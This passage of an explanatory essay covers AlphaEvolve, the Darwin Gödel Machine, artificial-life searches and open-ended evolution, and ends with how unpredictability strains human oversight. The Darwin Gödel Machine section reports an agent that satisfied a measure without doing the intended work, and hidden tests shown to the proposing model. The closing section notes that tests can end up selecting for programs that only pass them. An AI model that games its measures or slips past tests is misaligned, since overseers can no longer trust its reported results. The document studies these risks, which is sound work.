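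The saving of one multiplication grows with larger matrices, because the method can be applied to blocks within blocks. A matrix 4,096 entries wide has six such levels (4⁶ = 4,096), and (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, so the new method needs about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. That doesn't make it 12 per cent faster, since additions and moving data also take time. The method also saves nothing for matrices of real numbers, because a complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. Novikov and colleagues note that other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. The result is still solid, since anyone can check it with algebra.

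The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which it made progress, and advised on how to set them up. People had picked the problems as suitable, so the success rate does not apply to mathematics in general.

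### Savings at Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems.

| Task | Result that Google reported |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity on average |
| Dividing up matrix calculations when training Gemini | Makes that calculation 23 per cent faster and cuts total training time by 1 per cent |
| Running a central part of a language model | Makes that part 32 per cent faster for one configuration |
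| Designing an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips | Removes some unnecessary bits, which later design tools also caught |

The first result is a short formula. When a machine has run out of memory but still has free processors, those processors are stranded, because no new job can use them. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The evolved formula scores each machine as

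−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has *c* = *m* = 0.5 and scores −3. One with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free has *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, where it uses both resources evenly. On the second it would leave 72 gigabytes of memory with only 2 processors to use it.

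Thompson and Layzell never fully explained their evolved circuit, but an engineer can understand this formula in a few minutes, which is partly why Google chose it over a neural network. AlphaEvolve's output is ordinary source code, often with comments, because that is what a language model learns to write.

All these figures come from Google, and outsiders can't check them. The scheduling figure is probably the most reliable, because the team tested the formula on workloads that weren't used to evolve it and then measured the effect in real data centres. The 1 per cent reduction in training time drew attention because Gemini had helped to speed up its own training. But it was a single small speed-up, and it didn't make the model more capable.

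### Later versions and the people who set them up

Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) report that Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes one use of AlphaEvolve, improving code that calculates with encrypted data on Google's AI chips.

Other groups built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites EvoX, from March 2026. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. This suggests the approach works outside Google, although the comparison used AlphaEvolve's reported scores rather than new runs of both systems.

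People still have to decide what counts as a good solution, which can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that would guide it to valid solutions. Sims similarly had to specify that falling didn't count as walking, after his simulation produced tall creatures that fell over.

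### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs for other tasks but doesn't change its own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the programs being evolved also write the changes. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical *Gödel machine*, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for nearly all useful changes, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had their system make a change first and then test whether it helped.

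The programs that evolve are *coding agents*, each made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model instructions and tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Evolution could change the Python code but not the language model.

Every agent that can still edit code goes into an archive, and any of them can become a parent unless its score is perfect. If an agent has solved a fraction *α* of its test tasks and already has *n* working children, its weight in the draw is

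*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours those with few children. To get an agent's chance of being drawn, the system divides its weight by the total. With three agents in the archive, the draw might look like this:

| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
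| 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

The best agent is not the most likely to be chosen as a parent here, because the system has already tried four variations on it. The weakest agent still has a reasonable chance of being chosen.

Once the system has chosen a parent, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out the request on its own code, which produces the child. The term "self-modification" is therefore only partly accurate, because o1 decides what to change. Zhang and colleagues say the agent could in principle make this decision itself, but they found o1 better at reasoning than the other models available.

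The child first tries ten programming tasks. The system discards it if it can no longer edit code, and otherwise tests it further. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the child tries 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40 per cent of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents, it tries another 140. The system tests in stages because testing is expensive. A single run on SWE-bench created 80 new agents, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

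### Gains with and without the archive

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages. They also ran three simplified versions of the system. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the best agent solved.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
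| No archive (always modifies the latest working agent) | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| No self-modification (the starting agent makes every change) | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |

Without its archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower on SWE-bench than their own parents. Harmful mutations had played a similar role in the evolution of EQU in Avida.

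The evidence that self-modification helps is weaker. On Polyglot, the difference between 38 and 28 per cent is only five tasks out of 50. The team reports repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent, so it isn't clear how much the simplified versions' scores vary between runs. The full system also cost about twice as much per run on SWE-bench as the versions without an archive or without self-modification. Its advantage probably isn't all luck, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

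The improvements were practical. Agents became able to view part of a file and to replace one passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. On SWE-bench, the resulting agent performed about as well as OpenHands, a leading open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51 per cent of the same 200 tasks.

Some of these gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, while the starting agent solved 19 per cent. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini solved only 36.8 per cent of the full benchmark with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, barely more than the starting agent's 35.6 per cent.

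These scores come from one experiment with models from 2024 and early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, was no longer a good measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The rise from 20 to 50 per cent is still some evidence that the agent improved, because the first and last agents used the same model and could both benefit from anything it had seen in training. But the 50 per cent score is a poor guide to how well the final agent would do on new problems.

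### The experiment's safeguards

The agents ran in isolated environments with strict time limits and restricted network access. They could change their own Python code, but not the language model, the rules for choosing parents or the host computer. The researchers monitored the changes and kept the complete archive, so they could trace any feature to the step that introduced it and return to an earlier version. They did not use the evolved agents for real software work.

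When proposing an improvement, o1 was shown the hidden tests for the failed task, a weakness that could have let answers leak into the agents. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no memorised answers or signs of harmful behaviour. In a side experiment, however, one agent satisfied a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

These precautions seem adequate for a system that only improved its tools for editing code. Zhang and colleagues were confident that their work had been safe but thought scaled-up versions might not be.

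### Searching for artificial life

In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, language models generate variations. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, instead used a related kind of model for selection, to find interesting simulated worlds. Researchers usually choose the rules of such a world by intuition, run it and see whether anything happens. This was hard to automate because nobody had a good formula for "interesting".

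The team's substitute for a human observer was CLIP, a neural network trained on images and text from the internet. CLIP turns any picture or phrase into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to things that go together, such as a photograph of a cat and the words "a cat". Kumar and colleagues used it in three kinds of search:

- To find a particular thing, the researcher types a description, and the search looks for a simulation whose images match it.
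- To find lasting novelty, the search looks for a simulation that keeps producing images unlike its own earlier ones.
- To map the possibilities, it looks for a set of simulations that all look different from one another.

For the second search, the program compares each new image with all the earlier ones and records the highest similarity. If an image has similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 to three earlier images, the program records 0.9. The search selects for simulations in which the average of these recorded values is low. A world that freezes or repeats itself has a high average, because each new image closely matches an old one.

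The method found unfamiliar flocking patterns in a version of Reynolds's boids, and new moving patterns in Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, and the method also found grid worlds of that type that kept producing novelty by this measure. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the approach by using such models to steer Lenia simulations towards continual novelty.

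CLIP makes these searches possible, but it works only on what is visible in a picture. Ray found parasites in Tierra by reading the programs' code. In an image of memory, they might have looked much like any other short program. A model trained on human pictures may also fail to detect things that people have never photographed or described. Some experiments used a second model trained on images without text, which removes the influence of human words but not of human choices about what to photograph.

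### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Tierra. It used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, share a circular memory that typically has 8,000 cells. The goal is to crash the others and be the last one running. Some warriors scatter fatal instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and some search for opponents before attacking. They can overwrite any instruction, including their own.

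The experiment starts with one warrior. In the first round, the language model writes and modifies programs until one beats this warrior. In each later round, it tries to evolve a warrior that does well against all the previous winners together. Keeping the old winners makes strategies less likely to cycle, with an old trick working again once opponents have lost their defence against it. This could happen if each warrior faced only the latest winner, as Sims's creatures usually did. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

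Kumar and colleagues tested the evolved warriors against 294 written by people. After a single round of evolution, the warriors collectively beat or tied with 283 of these opponents, but each was a specialist that beat only about 28 per cent on its own. With more rounds, individual warriors did better against human-written opponents they had not evolved against. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which the team compared to the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

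The comparison with eyes may be right, but the language model may also partly explain why the runs converged. Every run used a model with the same knowledge of how people write programs, so it may have kept making similar suggestions. Repeating the experiment with random mutations would help separate the two explanations. Kumar and colleagues note that this is possible, but that random changes rarely produce a working warrior, so the search would be much slower.

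The warriors are also less independent than Tierra's programs, because a score based on their battles determines which ones the language model modifies next.

### Are these still paths that a machine found?

Hayles described artificial life as letting intelligence evolve along pathways the creatures find for themselves. It is debatable whether this description applies when a model trained on human text writes every variation.

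One reason to say no is that the individual steps are mostly familiar. The changes that led to the 48-multiplication method included added noise, penalties and cyclical schedules, all standard techniques in machine learning. Programmers' tools could replace a passage of text long before a Darwin Gödel Machine agent acquired that ability. People also wrote the starting programs and the tests. On this view, the systems mainly contribute a fast, persistent search through human ideas.

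On the other side, nobody had published a method like the one with 48 multiplications, so the model could not have copied it. AlphaEvolve also did worse when the team removed evolution and kept the same models, so the models' knowledge was not enough by itself. Kumar and colleagues argue that selection by a real test can take a search far beyond what a model learned in training. Human mathematicians also learn from textbooks, and we still credit them, rather than the textbooks, with their discoveries.

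The second case is stronger when applied to the results, and the first when applied to the steps. AlphaEvolve found a new combination of known techniques, and no person chose the order in which it combined them. It is reasonable to call this a machine discovery, but it isn't what Hayles described. Tierra's copying errors carried no knowledge of programming, so its programs evolved loop unrolling, a technique human programmers use, without any human example. A language model that proposes the same technique has probably been trained on text about it.

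Human influence on the variations probably also changes which surprises are likely. Thompson's circuit relied on cells that weren't connected to its output. No engineer would have suggested this, and a language model trained on engineers' work probably wouldn't either. Such effects are still possible when variations are tested by physical measurement. AlphaEvolve scored its matrix calculations by their running time on Google's chips, so an edit that looked conventional could have succeeded because of a hardware property nobody had considered.

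## Why evolved behaviour is hard to predict and explain

Ray, Sims and the Avida team wrote the rules of their own systems, yet all got results they hadn't expected. The table compares their systems with Brooks's robot, Thompson's circuit and the recent systems in which language models edit code.

| System | Who set the goal | What varied | What selected | Unexpected result | What people explained afterwards |
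|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks's Genghis | Brooks | Layers that Brooks added by hand | Brooks's own judgment | Little on record | Nearly everything, since Brooks chose each part |
| Ray's Tierra | Nobody, though Ray chose the rules for memory and processor time | Program code | Competition for memory and processor time | Parasites, cheaters and a trick for getting extra processor time | How individual programs worked |
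| Sims's creatures | Sims | Bodies and nervous systems | A written score or a contest | Tall creatures that fell over instead of walking | Why falling scored well, but not always how the controllers worked |
| Thompson's circuit | Thompson | 1,800 configuration bits | A score based on measured output | Cells that mattered without any path to the output | Most of the mechanism, but not the timer |
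| Avida's EQU programs | Lenski and colleagues | Program instructions | Competition for space and processor time, with rewards for chosen operations | A harmful mutation that EQU depended on | Each step in one line of descent, and which instructions EQU needed |
| AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine | Users and researchers | Code that a language model edited | Automatic tests | A new way to multiply matrices, and an agent that satisfied a measure without doing what it was meant to capture | The matrix method, which anyone can check, and the agents' changes, which the archive records |

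Surprises happened where researchers wrote the goal, where nobody did, and in Avida, which combines the two approaches.

People may be able to predict the general kind of result evolution will produce, predict the exact result, or explain it afterwards, and they can have one of these abilities without the others. In the toy problem of counting ones, anyone can predict that the population will be strings made mostly of ones. Nobody can predict the exact string that will lead in the third generation without the random numbers, but that string is easy to explain once it appears.

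Surprise at an evolved behaviour is not reliable evidence that the behaviour was unpredictable. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from one's expectations, so it depends partly on the observer. They also warn about hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it. Even allowing for that bias, Sims could have worked out by hand that a tall pole covers ground when it falls, so his surprise shows only that he hadn't made the forecast.

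### No method works for every program

Langton gave a more general reason why programs can be hard to predict. He started from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop, given its code and starting data. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program and input.

The proof starts by assuming that a program called Checker can always correctly determine whether any program will stop on given data. A second program, Contrary, takes the text of any program and uses Checker to test whether that program would stop if it received its own text as data. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if Checker's output is yes and stopping if it is no. If Contrary stops when run on its own text, Checker's output was that it wouldn't, and if it runs forever, Checker's output was that it would stop. Checker is wrong in both cases, so it can't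 exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to any other property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. Suppose someone had a method for telling whether a program ever prints the number 7. To learn whether program *P* stops, they could write a new program that runs *P* with its printing switched off and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 only if *P* stops, so the method would also solve the halting problem.

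Langton stated the result as covering any non-trivial property of an arbitrary machine's future behaviour. That is slightly too broad, since running a program for 100 steps shows whether it stops within 100 steps. He concluded that for some machines "there is no recourse but to run them". That conclusion does not extend to every machine. Turing and Rice ruled out a single method that works for every program, but they did not show that any particular program is unpredictable. A program that prints 1 and stops is completely predictable, whether a person wrote it or it evolved.

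The theorems also apply to designed programs, but programmers often avoid the problem by writing code in restricted ways. A payroll program that repeats a calculation once for each employee must finish, because the list of employees is finite. An evolutionary algorithm does not favour such code unless the score rewards it, so in practice an evolved program may be harder to analyse. Neither theorem implies this difference, which comes from how people write programs.

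Both theorems assume unlimited memory. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states, so if it runs without outside input, it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and in principle someone could check which. For Tierra, the practical obstacle is the amount of work this would take, not Turing's proof, because its soup of 60,000 five-bit instructions has 2^300,000 possible contents, a number with more than 90,000 digits.

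### Weak emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers a system *S* made of small parts that change according to a rule *D*. A large-scale property *P* of the system is weakly emergent if it follows from *D* and the system's external conditions, but can be derived only by simulation. The external conditions include the starting state and any chance events. The need for simulation does not make *P* mysterious.

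Bedau's main example is the Game of Life. At each step, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Two small patterns behave very differently (# is a live cell):

```
Blinker                      R pentomino
start   step 1   step 2      start   step 1
 .#.     ...      .#.         .##     ###
 .#.     ###      .#.         ##.     #..
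 .#.     ...      .#.         .#.     ##.
```

The blinker starts as a vertical line of three live cells. The two end cells have one live neighbour each and die. The middle cell has two and survives, and the cells to its left and right have three each and become live. The line is now horizontal, and the next step makes it vertical again. Since the pattern repeats every two steps, anyone can work out that it will be vertical at step 1,000,000 without simulating the steps between.

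Nobody has found a shortcut like that for the R pentomino, which spreads irregularly and throws off small moving patterns called gliders. Bedau asked whether it would keep growing forever. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out was to run it, and after 1,103 steps it settles into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Patterns in the Game of Life can also be used to build a general-purpose computer, so the halting problem applies, and no method can work out for every starting pattern whether it will settle down.

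Small changes to the rule can make the general behaviour easy to predict, though not the details. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau describes two such versions. In one, a live cell survives only with exactly three live neighbours, and any starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few small patterns that stay still or flicker. In the other, cells need exactly two live neighbours both to become live and to survive, and almost any starting pattern spreads into a chaotic mixture. After watching a few runs, a person can confidently predict either kind of behaviour, but only a simulation will show exactly which small patterns remain or how the mixture changes.

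Bedau argued that weak emergence is a fact about a system and not about human ignorance, because even a calculator vastly faster than any person would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from Wilson and others that a definition based on what people can't derive must be about knowledge. In practice, it is usually very hard to prove that no shortcut exists. Bedau accepted that if a shortcut exists, the property is not weakly emergent, even if nobody has found it. The claim that Tierra's history is weakly emergent is therefore a reasonable conjecture, but not an established fact.

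Simulating Tierra or Avida to get the exact result just means running the program. The behaviour of Thompson's circuit is harder to derive this way, because he and Layzell never got a simulation of the whole circuit to work.

### Chance and history

Two runs of Avida, a system in which self-copying computer programs mutate and compete, produce the same organisms if they use the same random numbers, but otherwise they diverge. This is why only 23 of Lenski's 50 populations evolved EQU, a logic function that tests whether the bits of two inputs match.

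Chance strongly affects evolution even when selection is working well. By the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's approximation, a new mutation that gives its carrier 5 per cent more offspring than average has only about a 10 per cent chance of spreading. Such a mutation usually disappears while it is still rare, because its few carriers leave no descendants. One run may therefore keep a useful mutation that another loses. Later mutations then have different effects in the two runs, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the genome.

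A fixed score can make diverging runs converge. In the problem of counting ones, every run eventually reaches the same string. Without an explicit score, runs may have no common endpoint. Langton (1996), in *A Dynamical Pattern*, described digital ecologies that stay stable for a while, collapse, and give way to new ones. A program's success depends mainly on the programs around it, so an early accident can change what selection favours later.

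Scholars have long disagreed about how far this applies to life on Earth. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life were rewound like a tape and replayed with different accidents, each replay would turn out radically different. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the same thought experiment to argue the opposite. Eyesight and flight are useful in many environments and can evolve by several routes, so he thought natural selection would almost inevitably produce them again, and eventually produce intelligent creatures with language.

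Bedau (2004), in *Artificial life illuminates human hyper-creativity*, considered both conclusions guesses. Artificial life researchers rerun evolution all the time, and Bedau wrote that they had learned not to trust their expectations about the results. He thought many reruns could reveal a general pattern behind the accidents, such as a tendency towards greater complexity. But finding one requires a system that keeps producing more complex adaptations, and nobody had built one. Experiments with Avida or Tierra therefore can't settle whether intelligence would evolve again.

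Evolution experiments can show smaller patterns that persist despite chance. *Robust monomer-distribution biosignatures in evolving digital biota* (2011) describes Avida runs in which researchers changed how often mutation supplied each of 28 instructions. Across four settings, the evolved populations kept much the same mixture of instructions. The instructions for reading a number, writing a number and performing NAND were always common, because programs needed them for the 73 tasks that earned extra processor time. Instructions that often killed a program were rare. A researcher who knew the tasks could have predicted much of this, although chance and history still affected the results.

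The same general outcome can also have different causes. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) reports that small and large Avida populations evolved complexity by different routes. A correct prediction that complexity will increase may therefore explain little about how it happens.

### When the novelty continues

The Game of Life can be hard to predict even though its rules never change and most patterns eventually settle down. Systems that keep producing new things add another difficulty, because their past behaviour becomes a poorer guide to their distant future. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines such open-ended systems in terms of an observer's prediction errors.

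The system produces a series of artifacts *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃ and so on, which could be programs, designs or strategies. An observer studies the first *t* of them and then predicts artifact *T*, which comes later. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the size of the error, and E for its average over the system's random variation. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
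- **Learnability:** for every *T* and every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

For an observer who stops learning, there is always a harder artifact to predict later in the series, but studying more of the series makes every remaining artifact easier to predict. The table gives some invented average errors.

| Artifacts studied | Error on the 4th | Error on the 5th | Error on the 6th | Error on the 7th |
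|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| First 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| First 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The errors eventually increase across each row, although the fifth artifact happens to be easier than the fourth, and they always decrease from the top of each column to the bottom. An observer who has studied only one artifact has an error of 9 on the seventh, and studying two more reduces it to 7.

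Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why a system must be both novel and learnable to be open-ended. If the screen shows random static, the viewer soon learns how the static is distributed, and after that no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the static stops being novel. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, the viewer may keep seeing new things, but studying the old channels doesn't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

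No finite table can show that novelty will last forever, so Hughes and colleagues allow a system to count as open-ended up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world. It kept acquiring new abilities at first, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Tierra might also have counted as open-ended early on, though nobody seems to have measured an observer's errors in predicting it.

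The definition is precise but has odd consequences. It requires that some later artifact always be harder to predict, but sets no minimum increase, so prediction errors of 5, 5.9, 5.99 and 5.999 would satisfy the novelty condition if they kept rising in this way. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues point out that a mouse could not learn from a series of new aircraft designs, while an alien who already knew everything about aircraft would find nothing new in them.

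Other researchers define open-endedness differently. In *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) list several definitions, including the possibility that complexity increases indefinitely and the continual evolution of new forms. They report that the field has no agreed measure, so a system could be open-ended by one standard and not by another.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt the definition by Hughes and colleagues and argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. This follows almost directly from the definition's novelty condition, so it is mainly uncertain whether a real system meets that condition for long. They also argue that small changes can cascade through such a system and make its history hard to reproduce. This is a serious problem for language-model agents that act in the outside world, where nobody can reset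 everything, but much less so in Avida, where a researcher can repeat a run exactly.

A system that keeps producing novelty can still be predictable in some respects, because under the definition the observer chooses which features count towards the error. An observer would do badly at predicting every instruction of Tierra's next successful program, but might do quite well at predicting only whether it is a parasite.

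### Foreseeing the general kind

Evolved programs sometimes resemble living things, which is some evidence that people can predict the kind of result evolution will produce. Wings evolved separately in insects, birds, bats and ancient reptiles, so similar problems sometimes lead to similar solutions. Lehman and colleagues found enough cases of digital evolution resembling nature to make this one of their four categories. A biologist who knew that Tierra's programs could run one another's code might well have predicted parasites. But the biologist could not have worked out from living parasites that a common one in Tierra would be 45 instructions long, or how it would find a copying routine.

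This evidence has some weaknesses. People usually noticed the resemblance after seeing the result, when it is easy to pick out whatever looks familiar. The evidence also leaves out evolved programs that resemble nothing in nature.

A forecast is better evidence, and Bedau describes one in *Weak Emergence*. In a model by Norman Packard, simulated agents search a grid for resources, and their genes determine how they respond to what they sense. In earlier runs with fixed mutation rates, populations had done best when the rate was near a transition that lay between about 0.001 and 0.01. At much higher rates they kept losing useful strategies, and at much lower rates they got stuck with poor ones. Bedau and his colleagues reasoned that if each agent also had a gene for its own mutation rate, evolution should move the rates into that range. It tended to do so in many simulations.

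The researchers also tested this explanation. If mutation rates balance the need for new strategies against the need to keep old ones, a population that suddenly loses its useful strategies should evolve a higher rate. At step 333,333 of one run, they scrambled the genes that controlled every agent's behaviour. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell as the population recovered. The researchers had correctly predicted how the population would respond, though they could not predict which agents would survive or what their genes would be.

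Forecasts of what will evolve work best when one advantage is strong enough to outweigh most accidents. For example, Ray could expect equal time slices to favour short programs. Forecasting is much harder when success depends on several advantages that change as the programs do.

### Are evolved systems harder to understand?

People can predict a system without explaining it. Langton's example is the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to predict how fluids flow. The flow comes from particles colliding, not from the fluid calculating these equations, and an accurate prediction can ignore the particles. A simulation could instead reproduce every collision, but Bedau notes that such a derivation can be too detailed for anyone to follow and can hide a simpler explanation. The Avida team could rerun an organism exactly but still had to take it apart to learn how it performed EQU.

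Whether evolved systems are especially hard to explain depends on what else people compare them with.

| Difficulty | Large designed software | Trained neural network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parts than one person can study | Yes | Yes | Only if it is large |
| No record of what each part is for | Sometimes, especially in old code | Yes | Usually, unless a language model wrote the changes |
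| Leftover or redundant parts | Some | Often | Often |
| Changes while people study it | When programmers update it | Usually not after training | Yes, while evolution continues |

A system can be hard to understand simply because it is large. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code, and no one person knows all of it. But its parts have names, and programmers usually record why they made a change, so someone who wants to understand one part can often start from its purpose and ignore most of the rest.

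Even small evolved systems can be hard to explain. Thompson's circuit used only 32 cells, but he and Layzell never fully explained it. In Avida's first EQU program, most of the instructions needed for EQU were also needed for simpler operations. Unlike evolution, a human programmer who reuses code this way probably has a reason and can write it down.

Trained neural networks are hard to explain for some of the same reasons as evolved systems. Both are produced by automatic search, so nobody gives each part a purpose. Language models add the problem of size, since they may contain hundreds of billions of numbers. Thompson's circuit also relied on unknown physical effects because it was evolved through tests on real hardware.

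Artificial life models typically keep changing. In *Artificial life*, Bedau contrasted them with neural networks that stop learning after training. Most language models still work this way, so researchers can study the same network repeatedly. In Tierra, a researcher can save one program and study it, but that program may have no living descendants by the time the researcher can explain it.

Evolution can produce results that are easy to understand. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula is readable partly because a language model wrote it, so how easily people can understand an evolved system depends on how its variations are generated as well as how they are selected. A fair test of whether evolution itself makes systems harder to understand would compare similarly sized evolved and designed solutions to the same task and measure how long engineers take to explain each. None of the six cases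 in the first table included such a test.

Langton noted that when nobody knows how to specify a behaviour step by step, the remaining option is to search by trial and error. Researchers therefore tend to use evolution on problems where they lack a good theory of the solution. Some evolved systems may also be hard to explain because the problem itself is poorly understood, and a person who solved it by hand might not be able to explain the answer either.

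## What unpredictability means for human oversight

Oversight is people's ability to observe a system, judge it, correct it and stop it. It doesn't require exact prediction, since people oversee dogs and employees without knowing exactly what they will do. But if people can't foresee even the general kind of thing a system will produce, they have trouble deciding what to watch for. Restricting the system until its products are foreseeable may remove the reason for running it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a tension between creativity and control.

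Ecoffet and colleagues separate what a researcher wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. Sims wanted his creatures to walk but rewarded speed, a mistake he could correct. In an open-ended search, the researcher deliberately rewards something other than the goal. Someone who hopes to evolve intelligence might reward only survival and reproduction, because intelligence emerged that way on Earth. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this researcher to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products.

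Agents that learn can also come to pursue things the search never rewarded. Hunger and sexual desire led our ancestors to survive and have children, but people now use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think much of what people value, including justice and creativity, depends on this freedom to do something other than reproduce. Most AI safety researchers try to keep a system's aims close to the ones its designers intended, and would treat such a departure as a fault. Human history is weak evidence that departures turn out well, because it is a single case, people are hardly neutral judges of it, and humans have harmed many other species.

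### When a safety judgement expires

Companies usually test a product, approve it and then sell copies of what they tested. Sheth and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for open-ended systems, because their products keep changing, so an approval may be out of date by the time anyone relies on it.

They express this as a limit on estimated risk. Let *h*(*T*) be the harm done by the system's *T*th product, and let *M*(*t*) stand for what an observer has learned from the first *t* products. The observer's estimate of the risk from product *T* is the average harm to expect, given that knowledge:

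*R*(*t*, *T*) = E[*h*(*T*) | *M*(*t*)]

The product counts as acceptably safe if *R*(*t*, *T*) ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is the most risk people are willing to accept. The judgement doesn't carry over to the system's later products if, for some *T*′ > *T*,

*R*(*t*, *T*) ≤ *ε* but *R*(*t*, *T*′) > *ε*.

Suppose a coding agent keeps rewriting its own tools, and an engineer has studied the first ten versions. The only serious fault would take 100 hours to repair, and the engineer accepts an expected loss of up to two hours per version, so *ε* = 2.

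| Version | Estimated chance of the fault | Estimated risk | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 1% | 1 hour | Yes |
| 20th | 2% | 2 hours | Only just |
| 40th | 6% | 6 hours | No |

The engineer can approve version 11, but that approval is no reason to run version 40.

In this example, the engineer already expects trouble and can schedule another test before version 20. The formula leaves out a worse case, in which the estimate is wrong. After ten versions, the engineer might put the chance of a fault in version 40 at 1 per cent (*R*(10, 40) = 1), and learn only from version 39 that it is 6 per cent (*R*(39, 40) = 6). For 29 versions, the engineer would have had no reason to schedule a new test.

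Novelty alone doesn't make a system more dangerous. A program that keeps generating new wallpaper patterns could meet the definition of an open-ended system and still be harmless. Sheth and colleagues' argument applies when a system's new outputs can also do new kinds of damage, which is much more likely for an agent that runs commands on a computer.

One remedy they suggest is to limit how much each product may differ from the last. This gives people time to keep up, but small changes accumulate. If each version may change 2 per cent of the code, fifty versions could replace all of it. The approval therefore also needs to limit the total change since the last full test.

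Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. This is plausible for a project with a fixed amount of time for testing, but it is too strong as a general rule. A better test could make a system safer without slowing it down or making its products less original.

### How a test becomes part of selection

Judgements about a program can become outdated as it evolves, and testing every new version may not fully solve this. If the test decides which programs get copied, it favours any program that can pass it, including harmful ones.

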